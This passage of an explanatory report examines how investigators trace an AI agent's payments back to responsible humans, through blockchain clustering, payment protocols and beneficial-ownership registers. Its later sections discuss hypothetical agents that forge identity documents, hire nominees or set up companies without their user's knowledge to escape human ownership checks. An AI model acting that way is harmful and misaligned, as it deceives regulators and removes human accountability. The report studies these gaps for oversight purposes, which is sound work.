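| Who chose the action? | The agent's log, and the history of the strategy's code | The agent |
| Who had the information and time to refuse? | What the screen showed, how long it was open, and the length of the queue | Nobody, for an error of this kind |
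| Who could stop it? | Permissions, the shift rota, and proof that the stop button works | Roy for this order; the risk manager for the whole agent |

The most accurate record would show that the agent chose the sale to pursue the desk head's goal, and that Roy released it. "Approved by Roy" is true but omits the most important fact, which is that the agent chose the sale. The answer to the third question usually determines whether an approval was a decision, because the power to stop an order is of little use to someone who can't tell that it needs stopping.

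If Roy had spent ten minutes considering the sale with the agent's reasons and the shipping company's accounts in front of her, her name would belong in the third row. It would also be fair to call the sale her decision as well as the agent's.

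## Tracing a payment address to the person or agent behind it

When an agent buys something, the seller and the companies that move the money keep records, even if the agent's operator keeps no logs. If the agent paid on a blockchain, anyone can read the payment record, but it contains addresses instead of names. An investigator usually starts from the settlement address, which sent or received the funds when the payment settled, and works back towards a person.

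### What the ledger shows

Suppose the café company's buying agent pays $40 for a report on what nearby cafés charge for iced coffee. It pays in USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems for a dollar, on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase started. A simplified version of the public record looks like this:

```
time          2026-12-01 11:04:07 UTC
submitted by  0x71c4...
from          0x9ab2...
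to            0x3fe8...
amount        40.00 USDC
```

These entries are good evidence that the payment happened. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes a case in which a US court accepted blockchain records as showing past transactions "with a high degree of confidence". But nobody in that case disputed whose address it was. The record above doesn't show who controls 0x9ab2, what the $40 bought, or whether a person or a program signed the payment.

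The payment record is easy to misread. The agent paid through x402, a protocol that lets a program buy something from a website with a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a steady value). The agent's wallet signs an authorisation, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The address after "Submitted by" is therefore the facilitator's, and the address after "from" is the payer's.

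Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted $44.1 million of x402 payments on Base over 280 days. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an x402 payment would have given $42.3 billion, because those addresses also move money for unrelated purposes. The blockchain doesn't label x402 payments, so Ling and colleagues had to match a general type of authorised transfer against a list of 30 known facilitators.

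### Ordinary wallets, pooled wallets and session keys

What an investigator can learn from the "from" address depends on the kind of wallet behind it.

An ordinary wallet has one secret key. If Alice gives her agent a copy, the agent can impersonate her, because their payments look identical on the ledger.

A service such as an exchange may hold money for thousands of customers in shared addresses. The ledger then shows the service as the payer, and only the service's own records show which customer requested the payment. Tracing the money further back may lead to the wrong person, because the tokens that left the shared address may have come from an unrelated customer's deposit. The investigator has to stop tracing at the service and ask for its records.

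A smart account is a blockchain account controlled by a program that follows rules the owner sets. The owner can keep the main key and give the agent a session key, which might work only until Friday and only for payments up to $50. Depending on how the account works, the transaction data can show which key approved a payment, so an investigator can separate payments made with the agent's key from those made with the owner's. The data can't prove that the agent used the session key, because the owner or a thief could also have used it.

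Consensys (2026), the company behind the MetaMask wallet, urged NIST in March to treat agents with unrestricted keys differently from agents with limited permissions that the owner can withdraw. Consensys has a commercial interest in this distinction because it sells accounts with limited permissions, but the distinction is sound. A limited key caps the loss from a faulty agent. If the ledger identifies the key, it also helps an investigator narrow down who acted.

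### A $40 purchase from instruction to settlement

Several companies handle some part of the iced-coffee purchase.

| Stage | Who holds evidence | What it can show about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for the report and sets a $50 limit | The contractor that runs the agent | Alice's request, if the log ties it to this purchase |
| The company moves $500 of USDC from an exchange to the agent's wallet | The exchange | The company's identity documents, the login that made the withdrawal, and the agent's address |
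| The agent requests the report and the merchant quotes $40 | The merchant | The item, the time and the agent's network address, but a name only if the agent had to log in |
| The agent's wallet signs the payment | The wallet provider | The customer's account, and perhaps which key or program asked |
| The facilitator, acting as payment processor, submits it | The facilitator | The two addresses and the merchant, but probably nothing about Alice |
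| The $40 reaches the merchant's address | Anyone who reads the ledger | No names |
| The merchant swaps its takings for dollars | The merchant's exchange | The merchant's identity, but not the buyer's |

An investigator who has only the ledger would probably follow 0x9ab2 back to the $500 deposit. If the deposit came from a known exchange's address, the exchange can look up the withdrawal and name the café company, though it will normally want a court order or a police request first. Getting from the company to Alice requires the contractor's log.

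The merchant can start from better information because it knows which order the payment was for. But if it sells through x402, it may never have asked for the buyer's name.

The wallet provider's evidence is often the most useful and the easiest to overlook. If the provider holds the private keys and signs transactions on request, its log should show which login or API key was used for each request. If four programs share an API key, the key alone would not show which of them made a request.

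### How investigators link addresses

A business may use thousands of payment addresses, so investigators try to group those that one person or organisation probably controls. Law enforcement widely uses this method, called address clustering, according to Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*.

A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses at once. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so if a $40 payment draws $25 from one address and $15 from another, the same party probably controls both. This inference is called the co-spend or multi-input rule. Its main weakness is the CoinJoin, a transaction in which strangers combine their payments to defeat the rule.

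Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, studied why the simple rule of grouping addresses that fund the same payment works so well, and measured how often people reuse addresses and how clusters merge. If address B funds one payment with A and another with C, all three join the same cluster. Merging also spreads errors. If an investigator mistakes a CoinJoin between 50 strangers for an ordinary payment, all 50 people's clusters become one.

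A Bitcoin buyer has to spend a whole coin and take back the surplus as change. Someone paying $40 from a $100 coin creates two outputs, $40 for the seller and $60 for themselves, and the $60 often goes to a new address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) explains that the blockchain doesn't mark which output is the change, so investigators have to guess from clues. A wrong guess groups the seller's address with the buyer's. Researchers also had little confirmed data for measuring how often each clue was wrong.

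Large services tend to build their transactions in distinctive ways, which software can look for. Analytics companies also use leaked data, court documents and lists of addresses that exchanges share with them. Investigators can buy something from a service and see where the money goes. For example, an investigator could buy the same $40 report to learn which address the merchant uses.

On Base, an ordinary transfer comes from one address, so there are no co-spent inputs to compare. Ling and colleagues instead grouped wallets that had the same unusual funder or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. One group contained 337 wallets that a single funder had supplied with identical amounts of $40 or $50. Together they made 31.6 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

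Ling and colleagues don't conclude that one party controlled every wallet in a group with a shared funder, even though the pattern looks like one operator paying itself. Companies that provide wallets for other people's agents also fund them from a single treasury. A thousand wallets with one funder could therefore belong to one operator or to a thousand customers, and the funding alone doesn't show which. For AI agents, treating a shared funder as proof of shared control is probably the most important error to avoid, because an ordinary business arrangement produces exactly the pattern that investigators used to treat as suspicious.

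Timing is also less helpful than it used to be. Machine-like regularity once suggested that a script was faking activity, but real agents also pay fixed prices at all hours. Some coincidences are still informative. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that had made 27 million payments to themselves and then all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. Their first money had come from the exchanges Binance and Gate, which would be the obvious places to ask for a name.

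### How often the links are wrong

The precision of a clustering method is the share of its links that are correct. If a method with 95% precision links 1,000 addresses to a suspect, about 50 of those addresses belong to someone else. If the case depends on two links in a row, one tying an address to the same party as a second address and the other tying the second to the same party as a third, both are correct about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). With five links, this falls to about 77%.

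This arithmetic is valid only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. If both links rely on the same misread CoinJoin, both will be wrong, and checking one against the other won't reveal the error.

*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) is the best available test of a commercial tool. It compared data from Chainalysis, the market leader, with records from three criminal services seized by police. Fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's attributions were false positives, so its precision was well above 95%. Thomson Reuters' *Crypto crime forensics evolve* gives the figures for each service.

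| Seized service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

At the worst of those rates, one or two of every 1,000 linked addresses would be wrong. But the tool missed three-quarters of BestMixer's addresses. An overseer can therefore put a good deal of weight on a link the tool reports, and very little on the absence of one.

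Assuming the same accuracy for agents' wallets would be risky. The three services were large criminal businesses that investigators had strong reasons to study. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time and that adding a second provider's data made it hard to generalise. A wallet that a contractor recently set up for one agent may have no history to draw inferences from.

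Swapping tokens can also interrupt the trail. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the spread of services that exchange one token for another without taking custody of the money. When no company holds the money, there may be no customer account to ask about, and the investigator has to use time and amount to match the tokens that went in with those that came out.

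### What courts have accepted

In the leading US decision, from February 2024, a federal court in Washington let the jury in Roman Sterlingov's case hear evidence from Chainalysis's software. Prosecutors had accused Sterlingov of laundering $400 million through Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed users' bitcoin to hide its origin.

The defence objected that the software's error rate was unknown, and Chainalysis had kept no record of it. Schwinger recounts that the judge relied on other evidence. The FBI had made test payments through Bitcoin Fog and identified five of its addresses by hand, and the software had found four of them. Experts for both sides could largely reproduce the software's results. The defence's expert called the co-spend rule highly reliable and objected mainly to the behaviour-based rule as error-prone. The judge discounted that criticism because the expert's employer was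 developing a competing version.

Five addresses are a small sample, and they are better evidence of how many addresses the software misses than of how many it wrongly includes. Wrong inclusions are the errors that matter to a defendant. The 2025 comparison with seized records is much better evidence of those, but the court didn't have it.

Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) notes that network addresses, forum posts and seized material supported the case against Sterlingov, along with clustering. The jury convicted him, and an appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

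Courts reject some experts, as in a 2023 case against Terraform Labs, where the judge excluded a witness who couldn't name any tool he had used professionally to review blockchain transactions. Admitting evidence means only that a jury may consider it, so an overseer who reads that courts accept clustering should still ask which rule produced a particular link and what else supports it.

### Identity checks and the travel rule

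After clustering has grouped the addresses, someone still has to put a name to the group. The name most often comes from an exchange, because anti-money-laundering law generally requires exchanges to verify their customers' identities before letting them trade. If the customer is a company, the exchange will usually hold its registration documents and the details of whoever opened the account.

The "travel rule" is meant to keep those details from being lost when money moves between providers. The payer's exchange must send the payee's exchange both parties' names and account numbers or payment addresses, plus something that identifies the payer, such as a postal address or date of birth. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard, and countries implement it through their own laws. The thresholds below are those in force in 2025, but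 lawmakers revise them, so an investigator needs the rule that applied on the day of the payment.

| Rules | When the travel rule applies between two providers | Wallets that people hold themselves |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | In full from $1,000 or €1,000; countries may accept unverified names and addresses below that | The provider gets the other party's details from its own customer |
| United States | From $3,000 | No provider at the other end to receive the details |
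| European Union | Every crypto transfer, whatever the amount | The provider collects details from its customer, and above €1,000 checks whether the customer controls a wallet they say is theirs |

None of these rules would add much to the iced-coffee case. The $40 went straight from the agent's own wallet to the merchant's, so no exchange handled it or had to pass on a name. The same would be true in the EU, where the rule has no minimum amount but applies only when a provider takes part. The $500 that first filled the wallet was below both the US threshold and the amount at which an EU exchange must check who controls the wallet. The ordinary identity check done when the company opened its account is what identifies it.

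Agents' payments are usually far smaller than this. The x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base averaged about 32 cents. Lowering the US threshold from $3,000 to $1,000, or even to $10, would not cover payments of that size.

If EU providers held both the agent's and the merchant's wallets, the $40 transfer would include the names of the providers' customers. The merchant's provider would then learn the name of the café company, or of the contractor if the contractor had opened the wallet.

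The check on self-held wallets has another weakness when agents are involved. A customer typically proves control by signing a message or sending a tiny payment from the wallet. An agent that holds the key can do either, so passing the check shows that the customer or something working for the customer has the key, but not that a person will decide how to spend the money.

### Payment schemes built for agents

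Several companies have designed payment schemes that could fill some of these gaps, though some schemes record a human's permission and others record only that somebody paid.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. AP2 produces signed statements called mandates. If Alice isn't there to approve the final order, the current version would work as follows for the iced-coffee report.

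1. The agent drafts the limits: one report on local prices, at most $50, before Friday.
2. Alice sees them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run ordinary code instead of an AI model, and approves them. The resulting "open" mandates include the agent's public key.
3. The merchant signs the contents of the order at $40.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key, and presents them with the open ones.
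5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying. The company that supplies the card or account details checks the Payment Mandate, which covers the money. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

If Alice is there to approve the finished order, the closed mandates carry her approval instead. A closed mandate with the agent's signature shows that Alice set the limits and the agent chose the report. A payment record normally doesn't show which of these happened, so AP2 is unusually helpful for working out who made the decision.

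AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a company checking a mandate rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential. In that case, the evidence of Alice's approval is the provider's statement. The specification also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so if a planning agent had passed the job on, the mandates might identify only the agent that paid. Nor does it set rules for how long anyone must keep the records or how an investigator can get them.

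For a complete picture, an investigator needs both the Checkout Mandate, which the merchant can supply, and the Payment Mandate, which the payment companies can supply. Both contain a fingerprint of the merchant's signed order, so the investigator can confirm that they belong to the same purchase. The agent should have copies of both, but its operator may be the party under investigation. Records from 2025 may look different. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the first version had three mandates, covering the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment.

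**Card networks.** Like AP2's mandates, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to give the parties to a card payment a signed record of what the cardholder authorised. Prakash lists it among the 2025 proposals for agent commerce. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants distinguish agents Visa has approved from unwanted bots. An agent's signature on a web request is good evidence of which agent platform sent the request, but weaker evidence that a particular customer wanted a particular item.

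An x402 payment proves that someone with the payer's key authorised a transfer to the merchant, but it contains no statement from a human. AP2 works with any means of payment and can add such a statement in a mandate, so an investigator looking at a stablecoin payment should still ask the merchant whether it received one.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that x402 had handled about 130 million transactions by May 2026 and had far more traffic than the other schemes the paper covers, which include AP2 and Visa's protocol. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of the payments on Base were fictitious, such as a wallet paying itself, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could have been independent spending. Only about $188,000 could be shown to have reached services in the main public catalogue of x402 sellers from buyers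 with no visible link to them, and some of those buyers may still have been connected to the seller. Because facilitators pay the network fees, an operator can inflate the transaction count at almost no cost.

The catalogue is still worth searching because each listing gives the seller's website and payment address. An investigator with an unknown settlement address may be able to find the seller's site in minutes. In June 2026 the catalogue contained 25,163 listings for Base but only 811 different payment addresses, and about half of the websites still returned a request for payment.

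ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents publicly on a blockchain, with a payment address for each. The address is initially the owner's, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet, so the entry is decent evidence linking the agent's owner to the payment address. If the owner sells the registration, the payment address is cleared. The ledger keeps the history of past owners, which a company's own register can lose when entries are overwritten.

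But the "owner" is another blockchain address, and nobody has to give a name to register. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Most were placeholders. The registry's customer reviews are also weak evidence of who is trustworthy, because 59% to 91% of the reviewers appeared to be fake accounts acting together.

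| Scheme | Record of the human's authorisation | What else it shows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Yes, either for the exact order or for limits on it | Whether the person or the agent approved the final order | Over 60 launch partners, which shows support and not use |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Yes, by design | The link between that authorisation and a card payment | A 2025 proposal |
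| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Limited | Which approved agent visited the merchant | Much less traffic than x402 |
| x402 | No | That someone with the payer's key paid | 137 million payments on Base by June 2026, about 85% of them fictitious or internal |
| ERC-8004 registries | No | Which address owns an agent and where it takes payment | Over 170,000 registrations, mostly inactive |

The scheme with the most visible traffic therefore records no human permission. The comparison slightly favors that scheme, because anyone can count payments on a public blockchain but only the companies involved can count card payments. For now, an investigator tracing a blockchain payment should expect to find no mandate.

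### When the account holder is the wrong person

Suppose the investigator traces 0x9ab2 back to an exchange, the exchange cooperates, and its documents are genuine. The documents show that the IT contractor's bookkeeper opened the account two years ago. The contractor uses the account to fund agents for 12 clients.

The bookkeeper has never heard of the iced-coffee report. The contractor is the agent's operator, but its principal is Alice, who doesn't appear in any financial record. The agent chose which report to buy. An investigator who stopped at the exchange would correctly identify whose account paid, but would be wrong about who operated the agent, whom it acted for and who chose the report.

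Identity checks exist to tell a bank or an exchange who its customer is, so this isn't a fault in them. Stricter checks would confirm the bookkeeper's identity more firmly but wouldn't reveal which of the 12 clients the payment was for.

The contractor can link payments to tasks with little effort by giving each client's agent its own wallet address and recording the blockchain's transaction number next to the task in its log. An investigator who has the payment can then find the task and should be able to trace it to Alice. If all 12 clients' agents pay from one address and the log contains only amounts, two $40 purchases on the same morning may be impossible to tell apart.

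## Identifying the human owner when a company holds the account

An exchange that looks up an account holder will often find a company. The contractor that funds the café chain's agents, for example, may be a company, and another company may own it. The investigator then needs to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company. Methods for doing this are well developed because anti-money-laundering law has long required banks and companies to identify beneficial owners. However, these methods were not designed to establish who decided on a particular payment.

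The usual definition comes from FATF, the body behind the travel rule. Its glossary defines the beneficial owner as the natural person (the legal term for a human) who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. Alice ordered the iced-coffee report for the café chain, so the search would continue past her to whoever owns the chain, even though the last part of the definition sounds like principal attribution. Only a human can be a beneficial owner, so an AI agent never qualifies, however much of the company it runs.

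### Ownership, then control, then a manager

Under FATF's rules, a bank looks for the human behind a company in up to three steps.

1. It looks for anyone with a controlling share. Countries can set a threshold, which FATF caps at 25%.
2. If nobody has such a share, or the bank doubts that the shareholder is really in charge, it looks for whoever controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors.
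3. If it still finds nobody, it records the senior managing official, such as the chief executive.

Under FATF's wording, repeated in Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), the bank's third step is to record the chief executive as holding that position. This doesn't make the executive an owner, because the definition of a beneficial owner is unchanged. An investigator who gets a name from a bank should therefore ask which step produced it.

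Suppose Marta owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the contractor. Her indirect share of the contractor is:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%

Her 30% indirect share is above 25%, so she is a beneficial owner. If she also held 5% of the contractor directly, her total would be 35%. Better Regulation's *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (2024) gives the EU's version of this calculation, which also multiplies the shares along each chain and adds the results.

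Now suppose that five founders each own 20% of the contractor. Nobody reaches 25%, so the first step identifies no owner. If one founder, Ben, can appoint most of the directors, the second step identifies him. If no founder has any special power, the bank records the managing director, who may own nothing and may have joined recently.

Small differences between countries' rules can change who counts as a beneficial owner. US bank rules count a share of 25% or more, while the UK counts only a share above 25%. If four people each owned 25% of a company, a US bank would treat them all as beneficial owners, but none would be on the UK register on the basis of shares alone. The EU's older directives also count only a share above 25%, but a new regulation will count 25% or more from July 2027. The new regulation also drops FATF's order for the first two steps. The European Union's *Article 51 Identification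 of beneficial owners for legal entities* (2024) requires checking for control by other means alongside checking for shares, so finding Marta's 30% would not end the search for someone like Ben.

### Who reports, who checks and who may look

FATF's Recommendation 24 covers companies and Recommendation 25 covers trusts (FATF, 2012). FATF revised Recommendation 24 in 2022 and Recommendation 25 in 2023, and last updated the full set in June 2026. National versions differ a good deal.

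| Rules in late 2026 | Who reports | Who checks | Who may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank checks | The company, when it opens an account | The bank | The bank, and authorities with legal powers to ask |
| US Corporate Transparency Act | Foreign companies registered in the US, about their non-US owners | The company certifies its own report | Authorities and some financial institutions, but not the public |
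| EU national registers | The company | The register, and banks that notice discrepancies | Authorities, banks checking customers, and people with a legitimate interest |
| UK register of people with significant control | The company | Companies House, the UK's company registry | Anyone, free of charge |

In the United States, the bank's own file is now usually the best source. A federal rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, requires the bank to get the name of everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. The file for the five founders' company would name one manager and no owners. The bank must verify the identities of the people named, but it can normally accept the company's word about their shares. The rule covers banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers. A crypto exchange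 that is none of these may collect the same information, but this rule doesn't require it to.

The bank's file can also be out of date. Banks used to repeat the ownership check whenever a company opened another account. They open 140 to 160 million new accounts a year for customers of all kinds, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. In February 2026 the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, relaxed the requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a bank now has to check only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures call for it. If Marta sold her shares in 2025 and the bank never heard about it, the file would still name her as an owner when the agent made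 a payment in December 2026.

The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to fill such gaps with a central database. The original rule required companies to report anyone who had authority over their major decisions or owned at least 25%, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *FinCEN Issues Final Regulations* (2022). It applied to about 32 million companies. An interim rule in March 2025 reduced that to about 20,000, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The change became permanent in August 2026. Companies formed in the US no longer have to report who owns or controls them, even if all their owners are foreign.

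FinCEN also plans to delete the information it already holds on US companies and US persons. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the change as removing a burden on law-abiding businesses without compromising national security. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports their arguments that the Treasury has exempted nearly everyone Congress meant to cover and that the deletion would deprive investigators of evidence. They have asked the court to stop the deletion, but it is unclear whether it has already begun. Most of the relief for businesses had already come with the interim rule. FinCEN estimated that the August rule would save only about $233,000 more in the first year, according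 to GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026).

**European Union.** *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) contains the new rules. It is already in force but, as Hogan Lovells notes, applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, national laws based on older directives apply. Companies report to a national register, which anyone could once search. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the provision that guaranteed public access, after a challenge in Luxembourg. *EU Court of Justice delivers blow to beneficial ownership transparency* (Pearson, 2022) describes the challenge as based on the right to privacy. Under the judgment, governments must weigh openness against privacy and data protection, according to Brychta's *Between transparency and protection of privacy*.

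An outsider must now usually show a legitimate interest to consult a register of beneficial owners. For certain trust-like arrangements in Italy, the local chamber of commerce decides who may see the information and whether an owner can stay hidden, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. The permitted grounds for hiding an owner include a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping or blackmail, and the owner being a minor (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Lawsuits over these rules kept the Italian register from operating, according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*. The court accepted legitimate-interest access to trust information on 21 May 2026, but Tax Justice Network's *Finally the European Court of Justice cracks down on trusts* (2026) points out that this didn't reverse the 2022 decision.

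A private investigator tracing an agent's payment should therefore expect to make an application and explain the case. A later judgment may also make it harder to trace a chain of companies without the register. IDPC's *EU law does not require the disclosure of information relating to all* (2026), from Malta's data protection authority, reports that the court has restricted the online publication of personal data about minority shareholders in public companies.

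**United Kingdom.** The UK left the EU before the 2022 judgment and has kept its register public. Companies must name anyone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or significant influence or control by other means. If the five founders have no special powers, the contractor declares that it has no such person and does not have to name a manager instead. If Marta's holding company has to publish its own owners, the register may name that company instead of Marta, and the investigator then has to look it up too.

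### How often the registers are wrong

*The Companies We Keep* (2018), by the campaign group Global Witness, analysed the whole UK register and found about 4,000 listed owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. About 335,000 companies declared no owner. Some of those declarations would have been true, as with the five founders in the earlier example, but nobody could tell from the register which ones. The UK began requiring directors and registered owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This should remove the young children from the register, but not real adults who lend out their names.

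A separate UK register covers foreign companies that own property. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) found that information about the beneficial owner was missing or not public for 71% of about 152,000 properties held through overseas companies. Often this happened without anyone breaking a rule. For example, a company could report a trust whose details the public couldn't see.

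The most direct way to keep an owner off a register is to use a nominee, who holds shares or a directorship in their own name for somebody else. If Ben pays a neighbour to hold all the shares in a company, the ownership calculation gives the neighbour 100%, and an identity check confirms that the neighbour is real. Finding Ben requires other evidence, such as who instructs the bank or where the profits go. FATF added definitions of nominees and the people behind them in its 2022 revision, but a nominee who doesn't disclose the arrangement looks like any other shareholder.

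Layers of companies work differently. Suppose Marta owns 70% of a company that owns 70% of a second, which owns 70% of a third, which owns 70% of the account holder. Multiplying the shares gives:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24%

A bank that only multiplied the shares would miss Marta, because she falls just below the threshold even though she can outvote everybody at every level. She would still count as a beneficial owner under the European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), which recognises indirect control through a chain of companies when there is direct control at each level.

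Setting up the layers has not been difficult. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that form companies for other people. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% didn't ask for any. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but the whole exchange took place by email, and an AI agent could handle that as easily as a person.

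### Companies that AI sets up or runs

The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, distinguishes four cases in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (May 2025).

| Who sets up the company | Who controls it | Where the human might appear |
|---|---|---|
| A human, using a false identity made with AI | The same human | Not in the filing, as with a nominee |
| AI, automating the work for a human | The human | As the owner, unless the human hides |
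| A human or another company | AI | As the founder and shareholder |
| AI | AI | Perhaps nowhere |

The first two are old problems on a larger scale. The second resembles the trade in shelf companies, which people set up in bulk to sell later.

The Tax Justice Network finds the third case more difficult. It contrasts an AI that makes its own decisions with a smart contract that buys gold below one price and sells it above another. The person who wrote the gold rule still controls the company, much as someone who creates a trust controls it through their instructions. But a founder with no technical knowledge has no real influence over AI decisions that even the developers can't predict. The Tax Justice Network concludes that such a founder couldn't reasonably count as an owner through control.

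This seems to confuse controlling a company with predicting what it will do. A founder can't predict what a headstrong chief executive will decide, but can still dismiss that person. A founder who can switch off the agent or wind up the company has similar power. In most versions of this case, the founder also owns the shares and so meets the first test. The Tax Justice Network mentions this solution but calls it a "shortcut", although it is the ordinary rule under the EU's definition, which covers anyone who owns or controls a company.

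In the fourth case, someone asks an open-source AI to make money, and the AI decides to set up companies. That person may own no shares and may not know the companies exist. The Tax Justice Network compares this to circular ownership. For example, John sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B, so the companies own each other and no human has a share in either. John is still easy to identify as the person in control if he runs the bank accounts and signs the contracts. If an AI agent does both, it may be impossible to identify a human owner using the control test.

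ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) takes this further with a hypothetical agent told to design the most appealing shoe. To find out whether it has succeeded, the agent decides to sell the shoe, for which it needs a company and a bank account. It might invent a passport, buy a shelf company or hire a human nominee over the internet. The UK's form for creating a company requires each initial shareholder's name and address, which an agent has no official way to get but could make up. Andres Knobel wrote both this article and the Tax Justice Network's, so they aren't independent support for each other.

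Knobel suggests that "humanless companies" may already exist without anyone noticing, because so few ownership registers are public. He gives no example and describes the article as exploratory. The version with a hired nominee is probably the most realistic for now, and it would leave an investigator with at least one human to question.

### Companies left with no members

US lawyers were arguing about companies without humans before AI agents could run one. Shawn Bayern (2015), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, claimed that the law on limited liability companies (LLCs) already allowed such companies. An LLC's members are its owners, and its operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. Bayern's method for creating an LLC without humans has three steps.

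1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person resigns, leaving the company with its property, its contracts and no members.

A widely used model law dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this, because the rule wasn't on the law's list of rules that founders can't change. Bayern also described an arrangement in which two LLCs own each other, so neither is ever without a member.

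Lynn LoPucki (2018) accepted much of this in *Algorithmic Entities* and worried that criminals would find such companies useful. LoPucki doubted that states would close the loophole, because they compete for company registration fees. Matthew Scherer (2019) rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, arguing that it misused laws written for businesses with human owners. A judge would have good reason to agree, since it would be odd for a legislature to create a new kind of legal person by leaving an item off a list. But a company can do a lot of business before anyone takes the question to court.

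Whether an investigator can find a human behind a memberless LLC depends on where the company keeps its money. No member owns a share, and a human meets the control test only if they can still change the agreement or the program. Under the 2026 rule, an LLC formed in the US has nothing to report to FinCEN. The company could hold a blockchain wallet without naming anyone, but it couldn't honestly open a US bank account without naming a human, because the bank has to record one individual who is responsible for running the company.

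### Whether configuring an agent counts as control

The contractor owns no part of the café chain but writes the instructions that the chain's agents follow. Someone at the contractor may be a beneficial owner of the chain if this counts as control by other means. Article 53 of the EU regulation defines control as the possibility to exercise "significant influence and impose relevant decisions within the legal entity". The definition doesn't mention software, and it covers people who could exercise such control even if they never have.

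Four arrangements suggest where the line might fall.

| Arrangement | Likely answer under the EU definition |
|---|---|
| The contractor configures an agent that buys cups, and the chain can dismiss the contractor | No. Buying cups is a minor decision, and the chain keeps the final say |
| The agent makes all the chain's major decisions, but the directors can override it | Probably not, as long as the directors could really use that power |
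| The agent makes all the major decisions, and only the contractor's chief engineer can change its instructions | Probably yes, even if the engineer never changes them |
| The engineer set up that agent, then gave up all access | Probably not. The engineer shaped the decisions but can no longer impose any |

The third arrangement is similar to a power of attorney, which lets one person act legally for another. The Tax Justice Network's proposals for FATF's glossary list a power of attorney as a form of control by other means. An engineer who alone can rewrite the instructions of an agent that runs the company has at least as much power as many people who hold a power of attorney.

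The same result is harder to reach under UK guidance, which generally excludes people who only advise a company professionally or deal with it under an ordinary commercial contract. A contractor would cite its service agreement, which would be a fair defence in the case of the cup-buying agent but a weak one if the chain's directors had no working password. An investigator should therefore ask the chain who can change the agent's instructions, who can stop it, and when someone last tested either power.

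Most agents that spend money resemble the one in the first row. So "control by other means" can cover someone who configures an agent, but probably doesn't in most cases an investigator will have.

### What a correct entry leaves out

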